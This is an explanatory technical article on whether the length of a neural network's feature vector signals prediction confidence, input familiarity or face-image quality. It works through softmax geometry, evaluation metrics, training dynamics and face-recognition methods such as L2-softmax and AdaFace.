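# Feature norm as a signal of confidence and input quality in vision and metric-learning networks

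## What is a feature norm, and what can "confidence" mean?

A neural network that recognises images turns each picture into a list of numbers called a feature vector, or embedding. The vector can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The arrow's direction mostly determines which label the picture gets, and its length is the feature norm. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers, so the vector (3, 4) has norm 5.

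The feature norm often rises with things people would like to measure. In many networks, a sharp frontal face produces a longer feature vector than a blurred one, and a familiar kind of object produces a longer vector than something absent from the training data. Classifiers return an answer for any picture, including pictures of things they have no label for, so a warning signal would be useful, and the norm takes almost no extra computation. How good a signal it is depends on what it is supposed to detect, and "confidence" has several meanings in the literature.

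### From a picture to a probability

A classifier is a network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog". Most of the network is a stack of layers that turn pixels into the feature vector, which has 768 entries in ViT-B/16, a common research model. The last layer holds one learned vector of the same length for each class, called the class weight vector. A model for ImageNet, the standard benchmark of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes and so 1,000 of these vectors. To score a photo as "dog", the last layer takes the dot product of the feature vector and the dog weight vector, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. It then adds a constant for the class, called the bias, to get the raw score, or logit.

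Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The class with the highest logit gets the highest probability, which many papers call the softmax confidence or maximum softmax probability (MSP).

The dot product has a second form, familiar from school geometry. Leaving the bias aside:

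logit = (weight norm) × (feature norm) × (cosine of the angle between the two vectors)

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) and *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (Tian, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) both write softmax this way. For any one picture, the feature norm is the same in every class's logit, so it scales all the logits together and cannot change their order. The predicted class is the one with the largest product of weight norm and cosine. Pearce and colleagues found that the class weight vectors had similar lengths in the last layers of various trained networks, so the predicted class is usually the one whose weight vector is closest in direction to the feature vector.

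The feature norm controls how lopsided the class probabilities are. Suppose there are two classes, dog and cat, with weight vectors of length 1 and no bias, and a photo's feature vector has a cosine of 0.9 with the dog vector and 0.1 with the cat vector. Softmax depends only on the gap between the two logits, which is 0.8 times the feature norm, so the probability of "dog" is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8 × feature norm)).

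| Feature norm | Dog logit | Cat logit | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.9997 |

Dog has the highest probability in every row and the angles stay the same, but dog's probability rises from a mild preference to near certainty. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any number of classes, multiplying all the logits by a factor above 1 leaves the top class unchanged and never lowers its probability. Engineers often divide all logits by a constant, called the temperature, to soften a model's probabilities. Doubling the feature norm has the same effect as halving the temperature. However, the temperature is the same for all inputs, while the norm varies from picture to picture, partly because training lengthens the vectors of easy pictures most.

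A large enough feature norm can produce a high class probability even when the feature vector points almost midway between two classes. *Angular Visual Hardness* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives a two-class example in which the feature vector is about 42 degrees from one weight vector and 48 degrees from the other. With unit weight vectors, a feature norm of 10 gives the nearer class a probability of only 0.67, while a norm of 100 gives it 0.999. *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification* (Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa, 2017) reports norms up to about 150 in a small network trained on handwritten digits. If the nearer class is the wrong one, a large norm gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1.

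The split between direction and norm is not exact, because the bias does not grow with the feature vector. A network with large biases could therefore change its predicted class as the norm changes. Pearce and colleagues found that biases in trained networks tend to be small, so this is a minor worry for most classifiers. A more practical problem is that the top probability mixes norm and angle. A cosine gap of 0.8 at norm 5 and a cosine gap of 0.4 at norm 10 both give 0.98, so the two cases can't be told apart from the probability alone. More broadly, Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that, for any given image, small shifts of ViT-B/16's feature vector along 767 of its 768 dimensions leave the top probability unchanged, to a first approximation. This is a decent reason to look at the norm separately instead of relying on the softmax probability to reflect it.

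The logit norm is the length of the list of logits, and it differs from the feature norm. In the dog and cat example, it is about 0.91 times the feature norm, but that ratio depends on the angles. Wei and colleagues hold the logit norm constant during training to curb overconfidence, and their results concern logits, not feature vectors.

### Cosine similarity and face verification

Some systems have no fixed list of classes. A passport gate, for example, has to decide whether two photos show the same person, and that person was almost certainly not in the training data. This task, called face verification, belongs to metric learning, which trains networks so that distances between embeddings reflect how similar the inputs are.

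In the usual pipeline, which Ranjan and colleagues describe, engineers train a network to classify photos of thousands of known people and then throw away the last layer. At the gate, the network computes one embedding for each photo. The system calculates the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings and declares a match if the cosine exceeds a threshold. The cosine is the dot product divided by both norms:

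cosine similarity = (dot product of the two vectors) / (norm of one × norm of the other)

This division removes the norm. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have norms 5 and 10 but a cosine similarity of 1, and a system that only uses cosines could not distinguish the three rows of the table above. The match score in face verification therefore does not depend on the embeddings' lengths, so the norm can serve as a separate signal about the photo.

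A verification system can wrongly accept photos of two different people or wrongly reject two photos of the same person, and moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other. Researchers therefore fix the false accept rate, the share of different-person pairs accepted, and report the true accept rate, the share of same-person pairs accepted. Ranjan and colleagues reached a true accept rate of 0.909 at a false accept rate of 0.0001 on IJB-A, a benchmark of faces in difficult poses and lighting. At that threshold, the system wrongly rejected about 9% of same-person pairs, which is its false non-match rate.

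### Correctness, clarity and familiarity

When someone writes that a large norm indicates high confidence, they could mean that the network's answer is likely to be right, that the input is clear, or that the input resembles the training data. These often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

These meanings of "confidence" can differ for a sharp photo of an unknown object. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. The picture may be clear, but it is unfamiliar and neither available answer is right. The classifier can still assign a high probability to one of them, because it learned only which features separate cats from dogs, and an airplane may have some of those features.

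A blurred photo of a dog is the reverse case. The classifier may misclassify it, but dogs were in the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts such a picture as in-distribution because its correct label is one of the known classes. Under this convention, an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when its class was never in the training set. The convention is reasonable, but a heavily blurred dog may look like nothing in the training data and still count as in-distribution.

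Even a clear picture of familiar things can have an uncertain label. Many ImageNet photos contain objects from several classes, but only one label counts as correct. Li, Lu and colleagues found that classifiers are much less certain on these photos than on other ImageNet photos, and that scores based on this uncertainty barely separate the multi-object photos from pictures of new classes. Pearce and colleagues illustrate the difference between these two cases with handwritten digits. A shape halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous however much data the network has, while a picture of clothing is a problem because the network learned nothing about clothing. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

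For faces, clarity can mean either image quality or biometric utility. Image quality in the everyday sense is about sharpness, light and noise. Biometric utility is how much a photo helps to identify the person correctly, which is what a face recognition system needs. A sharp portrait of someone looking sideways has high image quality but poor utility. *FaceOracle* (2025) defines face image quality assessment in terms of utility and cites a standard, ISO/IEC 29794-5, that covers both capture problems, such as poor lighting, and properties of the subject, such as head pose or an open mouth.

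### How researchers test each meaning

Confidence can mean how likely a prediction is to be correct. The natural test is to let the system reject inputs whose score falls below a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those. Suppose a classifier labels 8 out of 10 pictures correctly, for an error rate of 20%. If the two lowest-scoring pictures are the two mistakes, rejecting them lowers the risk to 0. If both were labeled correctly, rejecting them raises the risk to 25%, which is worse on average than rejecting two pictures at random.

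The risk-coverage curve plots risk at every level of coverage, and the area under it (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, where lower is better. Accurate classifiers get a low AURC partly because they make few mistakes. Shin and Kim therefore subtract the best AURC possible at the same error rate, so that the result measures only how well the confidence scores rank predictions.

Calibration is a stricter requirement. When a calibrated classifier gives answers a probability of 0.8, 80% of them are right. The expected calibration error groups answers by stated probability and averages the gap between stated probability and accuracy across the groups. For an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, Tian and colleagues list an accuracy of 96% and a calibration error of 0.023 on clean images. On corrupted versions of the images, accuracy dropped to 73%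 and the calibration error rose to 0.153, so the stated probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points on average.

Good ranking and good calibration do not imply each other. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and assigns confidence 0.8 to every prediction is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot help find the mistakes. One that assigns 0.99 to every right answer and 0.95 to every wrong one ranks perfectly but is badly calibrated. A feature norm of 20 is not a probability, so by itself it can only rank inputs. Calibration error applies to probabilities computed using the norm.

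The standard tool for testing whether a score measures the clarity of a face photo is the error-versus-discard curve, which *Considerations on the Evaluation of Biometric Quality Assessment Algorithms* (2023) traces to Patrick Grother and Elham Tabassi. Researchers discard the photos with the lowest quality scores, a few at a time, and check whether the false non-match rate falls among the remaining pairs.

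Slides from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, give an example with eight same-person pairs, three of which fail to match, for an error rate of 38%. Removing the pair with the lowest quality score takes out a failure and leaves 2 in 7, or 29%. The next-lowest pair had matched, so removing it raises the rate to 33%. Removing a third pair takes out another failure and lowers the rate to 20%. A perfect quality score would have ranked all three failures lowest, and the rate would now be zero. If the error rate is plotted against the share of pairs removed, a flat curve means the score has no bearing on errors. The right-hand end of the curve deserves little weight because few pairs are left.

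This test measures utility, so a score can do well on it without matching human judgments of photo quality. For ordinary photographs, Chen and colleagues use a measure based on human judgments, the share of annotators who pick a picture as an example of its class. This share falls when a picture is degraded, but also when the label is ambiguous, so it does not measure clarity alone.

**Familiarity** is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For the feature norm, this is the chance that a randomly drawn familiar picture has a larger norm than a randomly drawn unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the top softmax probability of a standard ImageNet classifier scored 0.85 on the easier collections of unfamiliar pictures and 0.76 on the harder ones. Many papers also report FPR95,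 the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass a threshold loose enough to admit 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better.

Researchers also use AUROC to compare right answers with wrong ones, so an AUROC figure is hard to interpret without knowing which two groups it compares. Doing well on one comparison does not guarantee doing well on the other. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks trained on the same 100 classes of small photos, one of them with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training picture into another. The CutMix network was better at flagging handwritten digits as unfamiliar but worse at separating its own mistakes from its correct answers. The paper argues for two separate scores with two thresholds, so a single number such as the norm may not be enough for both tasks.

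It is also hard to test familiarity separately from clarity, because pictures of new classes usually come from a different collection and differ in style, resolution or lighting as well. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared changes in appearance with changes in class, using pictures at similar visual distances from the training data. The detectors were better at flagging known classes drawn in an unusual style than at flagging new classes. A high AUROC may therefore come largely from how the pictures look.

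## Why does training give some inputs larger norms than others?

Differences in feature norm arise as a side effect of ordinary training, which does not directly set the norm according to how sharp or familiar an image is. Some explanations rest on proofs about how a feature vector's length affects the loss (the number that training reduces) and how one training update changes that length. These proofs assume that each vector can move freely, which is not true in a real network. Other explanations, based on how often the network sees a kind of input or which visual patterns it has learned to detect, rest mostly on simulations and experiments.

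### Cross-entropy lengthens the vectors of correct answers

Most classifiers learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that softmax gives the correct class. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Multiplying every logit by a factor s changes the loss to

loss(s) = log Σ exp(s × (z_j − z_y))

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and the sum runs over all classes j. The slope of this loss as s increases is

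slope = (Σ p_j × z_j) − z_y

where p_j is the probability of class j at that scale. The slope is therefore the average logit, weighted by the class probabilities, minus the correct logit. If the correct class has the top logit, no average of the logits can exceed it, so the slope is negative and the loss keeps falling as s grows. The only exception is a complete tie.

With small biases, the result carries over to the feature norm. *Feature Incay for Representation Regularization* (2017) states it for feature vectors directly: with the class weight vectors and all directions held fixed, the loss falls steadily as the norm of a correctly classified vector rises. In the earlier dog and cat example (cosines of 0.9 and 0.1), the losses are:

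| Feature norm | Loss if the photo shows a dog | Loss if the photo shows a cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 4.02 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 8.00 |

Training moves an image's feature vector in whatever direction lowers the loss. If the network correctly classifies an image of a dog, the vector gets longer. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, the vector gets shorter, unless training turns it towards "cat" first.

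Increasing the norm can also lower the loss on narrowly misclassified inputs, up to a point. Suppose there are ten classes, and a wrong class has a logit of 1, the correct class 0.9 and the other eight 0. The correct logit is above the weighted average of 0.37, so scaling the logits up lowers the loss at first, from 1.68 to about 1.0 when they are 4.3 times larger. Beyond that, the wrong class dominates and the loss rises. Decreasing the norm lowers the loss right away only for badly misclassified inputs.

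Early in training, clear pictures gain norm faster than borderline ones, but the calculation doesn't show that they end up with larger norms. In the two-class example, the outward push on a correctly classified picture equals the cosine gap times one minus the probability of the correct class. At norm 1, the push is 0.25 for a clear picture with a gap of 0.8 and 0.16 for a borderline one with a gap of 0.4. At norm 5, the clear picture has a probability of 0.98 and a push of only 0.014, while the borderline picture's push is still 0.048. The borderline picture could therefore catch up if training went on long enough and the angles stayed fixed, so something else has to explain why clear pictures still have larger norms in networks that train for a long time.

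*Feature Incay* makes the same point about saturation. Once the network classifies a training picture correctly and confidently, the picture contributes almost nothing to its own further learning. The norm at which this happens depends on the number of classes. If all weight vectors have length 1, and a feature vector points exactly along its own class's weight vector and is perpendicular to the others, a probability of 0.99 requires a norm of about 6.8 with 10 classes and 11.5 with 1,000.

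Wei and colleagues tracked the average logit norm of a network as it trained on CIFAR-10 and found that cross-entropy kept increasing it, even though scaling the logits doesn't change accuracy. The norm also rose for photos of house numbers. The network never trained on these, so the growth must have spread to them through the weights that all inputs share. This general rise does little to explain why familiar pictures should end up with larger norms than unfamiliar ones.

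Feature norms need not keep growing under other losses. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained small networks with cross-entropy for 200 passes through the data, then switched to a squared loss, which penalises overshooting because it sets a target of 1 for the correct logit and 0 for the rest. The training also used weight decay, which shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at every step. When Rupa multiplied the feature vectors by 0.3 or by 3 and resumed training, the mean feature norm returned to the same value both times. With cross-entropy alone, it was still about ten times that value after 600 passes. The value depended heavily on the setup, and changing the architecture shifted it by 23% on one dataset and by 458% on another. Raw norms from different networks are therefore hard to compare.

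### Cosine losses and the perpendicular step

Many embedding networks train on losses that depend only on cosine similarity. Contrastive learning, for example, trains a network to give two altered copies of the same picture a high cosine similarity and different pictures a low one. A vector's norm has no effect on such a loss, yet the trained networks still produce vectors with very different norms. *Deep Metric Learning with Spherical Embedding* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2020) reports a wide spread of norms in networks trained with a cosine loss on photos of birds and cars.

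When a loss depends only on an embedding's direction, as the cosine-based softmax losses common in face recognition do, changing the embedding's length doesn't change the loss. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the embedding. For a single pair of embeddings, the size of the gradient is sin(angle) / norm, where the angle is between the embedding and its partner. The norm is in the denominator because moving the tip of a long vector sideways by a given distance turns it less than it would turn a short one.

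A perpendicular step always makes the vector longer, by the Pythagorean theorem:

(new norm)² = (old norm)² + (learning rate × sin(angle) / old norm)²

The learning rate sets the size of each update. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an angle of 60 degrees, one step has these effects:

| | Starting norm 1 | Starting norm 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sideways step | 0.087 | 0.0087 |
| Norm after the step | 1.0037 | 10.000004 |
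| Turn towards the partner | 4.9 degrees | 0.05 degrees |

*Weight Normalization* (2016) used the same Pythagorean argument for the weight vectors inside a network. *NormFace* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2017) applied it to face embeddings, and Zhang, Li and Zhang worked out how different optimizers change it. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) extended it to InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss. InfoNCE also pushes the embeddings of different pictures apart, and the gradient of that push is likewise perpendicular to the embedding and shrinks as the norm grows.

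Long vectors learn slowly. Draganov and colleagues prove a bound for two embeddings of equal norm that each take one step towards the other:

increase in cosine similarity < 2 × learning rate × sin²(angle) / norm²

In the example above, the bound is 0.15 at norm 1 and 0.0015 at norm 10. The actual increase at norm 1 is about 0.141, so the bound is fairly tight. At angles above 90 degrees, the increase can slightly exceed the bound, because the proof drops a term that is harmless only at smaller angles. At 120 degrees, with norm 1 and the same learning rate, the cosine rises by 0.156, while the bound is still 0.15. This doesn't affect the dependence on the square of the norm. Draganov and colleagues also found that by the sixteenth pass through the data, at most 1% of matching pairs were more than 90 degrees apart.

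They also checked the slowdown on 500 pairs of random points, applying the cosine gradient directly to the points until the average similarity within pairs passed 0.999. Large norms delayed reaching this threshold far more than large angles did. An angle causes much delay only when the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, whereas a norm has no upper limit.

The lengthening is a weak effect that comes entirely from the finite size of the steps. *Optimization Theory for ReLU Neural Networks Trained with Normalization Layers* (2020) notes that a normalised weight vector keeps its length if training proceeds in infinitely small steps, and lengthens only under ordinary gradient descent. For the embedding at norm 1, halving the learning rate and taking two steps instead of one gives about half the growth. Growth also slows as the vector gets longer. If competing pulls kept the angle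 at 60 degrees, 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 would increase the norm from 1 to about 3.5, and 100,000 steps would increase it to about 6.2.

The Adam optimizer rescales each update by the size of recent gradients. Zhang and colleagues show that under Adam, the angle a vector turns in each update is inversely proportional to its norm, rather than to the square of its norm as in plain gradient descent. A vector of norm 10 therefore turns about 10 times more slowly than one of norm 1, instead of 100 times. With momentum, which adds in a share of earlier updates, the norm is no longer guaranteed to grow at every step, because those updates were perpendicular to the vector's earlier directions rather than its current one.

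### Frequent and typical inputs

If each update lengthens a vector, the vectors that receive the most updates should end up longest. Draganov and colleagues tested this in a small simulation. They chose four random directions in an 11-dimensional space as class centres, scattered 1,000 points around each, and multiplied the points by a random matrix to produce 64-dimensional inputs. They then trained a two-layer network to map these inputs back to 11 dimensions, with a version of InfoNCE that treats two points from the same class as a matching pair.

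After training, embeddings in crowded regions, as measured by distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour, tended to have larger norms, and no embedding in the densest regions had a small one. When the classes were made unequal, with the first supplying about half of the samples, the second about a quarter, and so on, frequent classes ended up with larger average norms than rare ones.

Draganov and colleagues attribute both results to the number of updates, but the perpendicular-step argument alone does not explain them. The step is proportional to the sine of the angle between matching embeddings, so each update adds very little length in a crowded region, where those embeddings already point the same way. The embedding of an ambiguous input that never aligns with its partners would keep growing faster. The argument also does not explain the effect of class size, because ordinary training uses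 each picture once per pass through the data. If vectors moved freely, pictures in large classes would not get more updates than others.

The missing factor is probably that all inputs share the same weights. In the simplest network, a single matrix W turns an input x into the embedding Wx. An update for picture A changes W and moves A's embedding perpendicular to itself, as in the free case. It also moves picture B's embedding along the same line, by an amount proportional to the dot product of the two inputs. If A and B look alike and have similar embeddings, the move is nearly perpendicular to B's embedding too, so it lengthens both. Pictures from a large class would therefore lengthen one another's embeddings. This would explain the simulation, but the argument is informal, and Draganov and colleagues list a formal bound relating the norm to accuracy or to dissimilarity from the training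 data as an open question.

Shared weights can also make vectors shorter. If B's embedding points in a quite different direction from A's, an update for A can move B's embedding partly toward the origin. In tests on real photographs, Draganov and colleagues saw average norms fall even without weight decay in SimSiam, a method that pulls matching embeddings together but has no term to push others apart. They suggest that one set of weights may be unable to lengthen every embedding at once.

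Weight decay counteracts norm growth more directly, since smaller weights generally produce shorter embeddings. In SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, norms grew unchecked without weight decay. With a suitable amount, they fell gradually over training and accuracy improved, but with far too much, training collapsed. So in networks used in practice, embeddings often get shorter during training. The frequency account could still hold if frequent inputs shrink less than rare ones, but it has to be about relative length.

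For ordinary classifiers, however, some theory suggests that classes with more training examples do not get longer feature vectors. *Imbalance Trouble* (2022) proves, for an idealised model in which feature vectors are free variables, that these classes get longer weight vectors. *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds the same for weight vectors in a related model with penalties on length, but finds that the feature vectors of frequent classes are the same length as those of rare classes or shorter. A rough reason is that a class has a single weight vector but one feature vector per example. If a class has thousands of examples, lengthening its weight vector adds less to the penalty than lengthening thousands of feature vectors.

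The disagreement with the simulation probably comes from the loss. A cosine loss does not depend on feature length, whereas in a classifier that uses dot products, a longer weight vector can have the same effect as a longer feature vector. Interpreting the norm as a measure of how common an input was requires knowing how the network was trained. Even then, the idealised models describe the end point of training, which a real network may never reach.

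*PACE* (2026) offers some indirect evidence on whether crowding determines norm. It scales embeddings to length 1, projects them onto their main directions of variation and colours each point by its original norm. Under cosine training, long and short embeddings were thoroughly mixed in all four random subsets of the data. If crowding determined norm, we would expect long embeddings to gather in the crowded directions. The mixing is only mild evidence against the density account, because the projection could easily hide crowding in the full space. Under dot-product training, long embeddings gathered in one region and short ones in another, and direction alone largely predicted the norm.

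### Missing features

The remaining explanation applies to the many networks in which each number in a feature vector is positive when some learned pattern is present in the picture and zero otherwise. A picture of a new kind of object contains fewer of the learned patterns, so fewer of the numbers are positive and the vector is shorter. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue that detectors based on the top logit work this way, responding to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

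In one experiment, a network learned to classify six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. On average, about 10 units had activations above 1 for images from those six classes, compared with about 6 units for images from the other four. If each of those units had an output of exactly 1 and the rest had 0, the feature norms would be about 3.2 and 2.4, which illustrates how missing patterns could shorten a vector.

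One experiment tested whether the missing units were responding to the object rather than the background. It used photographs that come with an outline of each object, blurred the object heavily, left the rest of the picture alone and recorded which units changed. Some units were more active when the object was visible and also raised the logit of the predicted class. In the picture with the lowest top logit, these units accounted for 6.2 points of the drop in the logit relative to a typical picture of a known object, and all other types of unit together accounted for about 1.3. Across 857 pictures of new objects, units of this type accounted for nearly all of the variation in the novelty score. Blurring leaves the object's outline intact, so the test could miss units that respond only to outlines.

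Dietterich and Guyer also derived three predictions from the hypothesis and tested them:

- The top logit should beat methods that measure distance from the training data using every unit, because only some units matter for a given class. On CIFAR-10, the top logit had an AUROC of 0.88 for separating known from new classes, against 0.60 for the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of distance to the nearest class average.
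- Hiding a familiar object should make it look new. The AUROC for known against new objects was 0.67 with intact pictures and 0.54, close to guessing, when they blurred the known objects.
- Training on extra classes should help, because the network learns more patterns. Adding 80 other classes to 10 known ones raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89.

All three results matched the predictions. However, most of the evidence concerns the top logit, and the link to the feature norm rests mainly on counts of active units. The third result could also come from the saturation effect described earlier. Average activations rose from 0.34 to 0.51 with the extra classes, which Dietterich and Guyer attribute to cross-entropy needing a higher top logit to bring the probability close to 1. This could explain the longer vectors without any new patterns.

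The hypothesis also implies some failures. A picture that contains both a familiar and an unfamiliar object will activate all the familiar units, and the new object will go undetected. Dietterich and Guyer expect that an attacker could easily disguise a new object as a known one by making small changes to the pixels that raise one class's logit.

### Telling the accounts apart

These mechanisms can operate together. A new photo of a dog and a photo of a kind of animal the network has never seen were both absent from training, so growth during training can affect their norms only through what they share with the training pictures. Learned patterns are an obvious candidate. Growth would then explain why the network responds strongly to common patterns, and feature detection would explain why a given picture triggers few or many of those responses.

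One experiment that could separate the two explanations is to scale every feature vector to length 1 and count the active units again. If unfamiliar pictures lack certain patterns, they should still activate fewer units, but if all their activations are just weaker, the difference should disappear. Dietterich and Guyer's published counts don't settle the question. Unfamiliar pictures had fewer units above all but the lowest thresholds, which uniformly weaker activations would also produce.

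Changing the learning rate would test the perpendicular-step account. Smaller steps, and proportionally more of them, should reduce differences in norm that come from Pythagorean growth but should not affect which patterns a picture contains. Another test is to change how often the network sees the same pictures. Draganov and colleagues' account predicts longer vectors for pictures that appear more often. The penalised classifier models predict vectors of the same length or shorter, and the familiarity hypothesis predicts little change as long as the network learns the relevant patterns either way.

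Cross-entropy cannot be the whole explanation, because Tack and colleagues, cited by Dietterich and Guyer, found smaller norms for new classes in a network trained contrastively, without labels. Park and colleagues explain the gap between known and new classes in ordinary classifiers differently, arguing that the norm acts as the confidence of a classifier hidden inside the network. The blurring experiment fits the familiarity hypothesis best, since the blurred objects came from classes well covered in training but scored almost as low as objects from new classes. If the same holds for faces, a blurred photo should get a shorter vector even when the network was trained on many photos of that person.

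## Does the norm of a face embedding follow image quality by itself?

Blurred and badly lit faces tend to get embeddings with smaller norms, even when the training loss doesn't encourage this. A very small norm is a fairly good sign that a face photo is poor. Among decent photos the norm is a much weaker guide, and the better ones may even have smaller norms. Researchers disagree partly because they use "quality" to mean different things.

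### Short vectors and failed matches

Parde, Castillo and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image*, examined the embeddings that two face networks produced for about 24,500 images of 500 people. Image quality rose steadily with the embedding's norm, which is its distance from the origin. The images nearest the origin showed extreme views, covered faces, poor contrast or low resolution. A linear classifier could also estimate from the embeddings how far the head was turned, to within about 9 degrees. So a network trained only to tell people apart still encodes information about viewing conditions.

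Ranjan and colleagues tested whether recognition is also worse for vectors with small norms. They used the IJB-A benchmark, which groups the photos and video frames of one person into a template and has systems compare templates. They computed one vector per template with a network trained on ordinary softmax, then sorted the templates by norm into three groups: below 90, 90 to 150, and above 150. This gives six kinds of pair, from low-low to high-high. Recognition was very poor for low-low pairs and best for high-high pairs, with large differences between the kinds of pair.

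The match scores came from cosines, which ignore vector length, so the short vectors must have had unreliable directions. A template's vector is an average over its images, though, and averaging vectors that point in different directions shortens the result. Two vectors of norm 150 at right angles average to a vector of norm 106. Some templates may therefore have had low norms because their images' vectors pointed in different directions, not only because the images were bad. The cut-offs of 90 and 150 are also specific to this network.

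### Fixing the norm

Training sets for face recognition contain many clear frontal faces and few difficult ones. Ranjan and colleagues argue that training with softmax lowers the average loss on such data by lengthening the vectors of easy faces rather than fitting the hard ones. This fits the earlier dog and cat example, in which training can lower the loss by changing a vector's length but not its direction. However, the argument doesn't account for easy faces contributing little once the network is confident about them, which should leave the hard faces with a larger share of the training signal. Ranjan and colleagues did not measure that share.

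Their remedy, L2-softmax, divides each feature vector by its norm and multiplies it by a constant, α, before the last layer. Every feature vector then has the same length, so training can reduce the loss only by changing angles or the last layer's weights. This rescaling does not change the cosine scores at test time.

The norm needed for a high probability grows with the number of classes, as the earlier calculation showed, so α must not be too small. Ranjan and colleagues estimate the minimum in much the same way, assuming that the class weight vectors have length 1 and that each one has a single opposite and is perpendicular to all the others. If C is the number of people in the training set, a face that points exactly at its own weight vector reaches a probability of p when α is about

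α = ln(p × (C − 2) / (1 − p))

For 13,403 people and a probability of 0.9, this comes to 11.7. The results on IJB-A agree with it, as these true accept rates at a false accept rate of 0.0001 show:

| Training loss | True accept rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.553 |
| L2-softmax, α = 8 | 0.257 |
| L2-softmax, α = 12 | 0.620 |
| L2-softmax, α = 24 | 0.744 |
| L2-softmax, α learned in training | 0.698 |

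The agreement may be partly luck, because the assumed arrangement needs fewer than 1,024 classes (twice the 512 dimensions) and the smaller training set had 13,403 people. With 58,207 people, the formula gives an α of about 13, but gains over softmax appeared only from about 30. On the smaller set, a learned α did worse than the best fixed α because the network raised it, which loosened the constraint. On the larger set, the learned α and a fixed α of 50 both reached 0.832, against 0.730 for ordinary softmax.

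These gains are large, but they don't prove the diagnosis. Fixing the norm also makes the training objective more like the cosine comparison used at test time, which Ranjan and colleagues list as a separate advantage, and the improvement could come from that instead.

### Giving good photos more weight

A system that has several photos of one person usually combines them into one vector. A plain average gives a sharp portrait and a blurred video frame equal weight. *Crystal Loss and Quality Pooling for Unconstrained Face Verification and Recognition* (Ranjan, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) keeps the fixed-norm loss, renamed Crystal Loss, and adds a weighted average. Feature norms could serve as the weights, but the paper instead bases them on a separate face detector's estimate of the probability that it has found a face. That probability is higher for clear frontal faces than for blurred or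 sideways ones.

For a detection probability p, the method computes half the logarithm of p / (1 − p), caps it at 7 and multiplies it by a constant λ. A softmax across the person's images then turns these values into weights. With λ = 0.3, two photos with detection probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60 get weights of 0.65 and 0.35. On the IJB-C benchmark, at a false accept rate of one in a million, the true accept rate was 76.5% for the plain average, 79.0% at λ = 0.2 and 76.3% at λ = 0.5, where the stronger preference for good photos threw away useful information.

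The same paper reports that two poor photos of different people often get a high similarity score. To counter this, Ranjan and colleagues reduced the score by a factor of 1.1 when neither side of a comparison had a detection probability above 0.75. This raised the true accept rate from 66.6% to 71.4% at a false accept rate of one in ten million, but lowered it by a few tenths of a percentage point or less at looser thresholds.

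*Quality-Aware Prototype Memory for Face Representation Learning* (2023) weights each face by its feature norm divided by the largest norm in the training batch. Averaging raw embeddings has a similar effect without explicit weights, because longer vectors have more influence on the direction of the average.

### AdaFace: using the norm to choose the margin

Modern face losses multiply each cosine by a constant, usually 64, before softmax. They also apply a margin so that the correct person's score has to exceed the others by a clear amount. ArcFace adds the margin to the angle, and CosFace subtracts it from the cosine. Both use the same margin for every photo.

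In *AdaFace*, Kim, Jain and Liu (2022) wanted to treat photos differently according to quality. The network can learn from a hard photo if it is clear, but not from one so degraded that nobody could identify the person. Such unidentifiable photos always count as hard, and if the loss stresses them, the network may lower it by using clothing colour or image resolution instead of the face.

AdaFace uses the feature norm as a proxy for image quality because running a quality-assessment program on every image during training would be slow. The paper tests this proxy on 1,534 training images scored with BRISQUE, a program that rates a picture's quality without needing an undamaged original. By the end of training, the feature norm had a correlation of 0.52 with 1 − BRISQUE, where higher means better quality. This correlation was visible early in training and was always higher than the correlation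 between quality and the probability of the correct class. A network trained with ArcFace showed a similar correlation. ArcFace's loss depends only on angles, so the link cannot come from the loss rewarding long vectors for good photos.

With a correlation of 0.52, a straight-line fit on the norm accounts for about 27% of the variation in the quality score. The researchers randomly cropped, blurred or recoloured training images, which may explain part of this correlation. In a similar sample, 62% of the low-norm images had at least one such change, compared with 38.5% of the rest.

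AdaFace first converts the norm to a scale from −1 to 1:

q = (norm − average norm) × 0.33 / standard deviation, clipped to the range from −1 to 1

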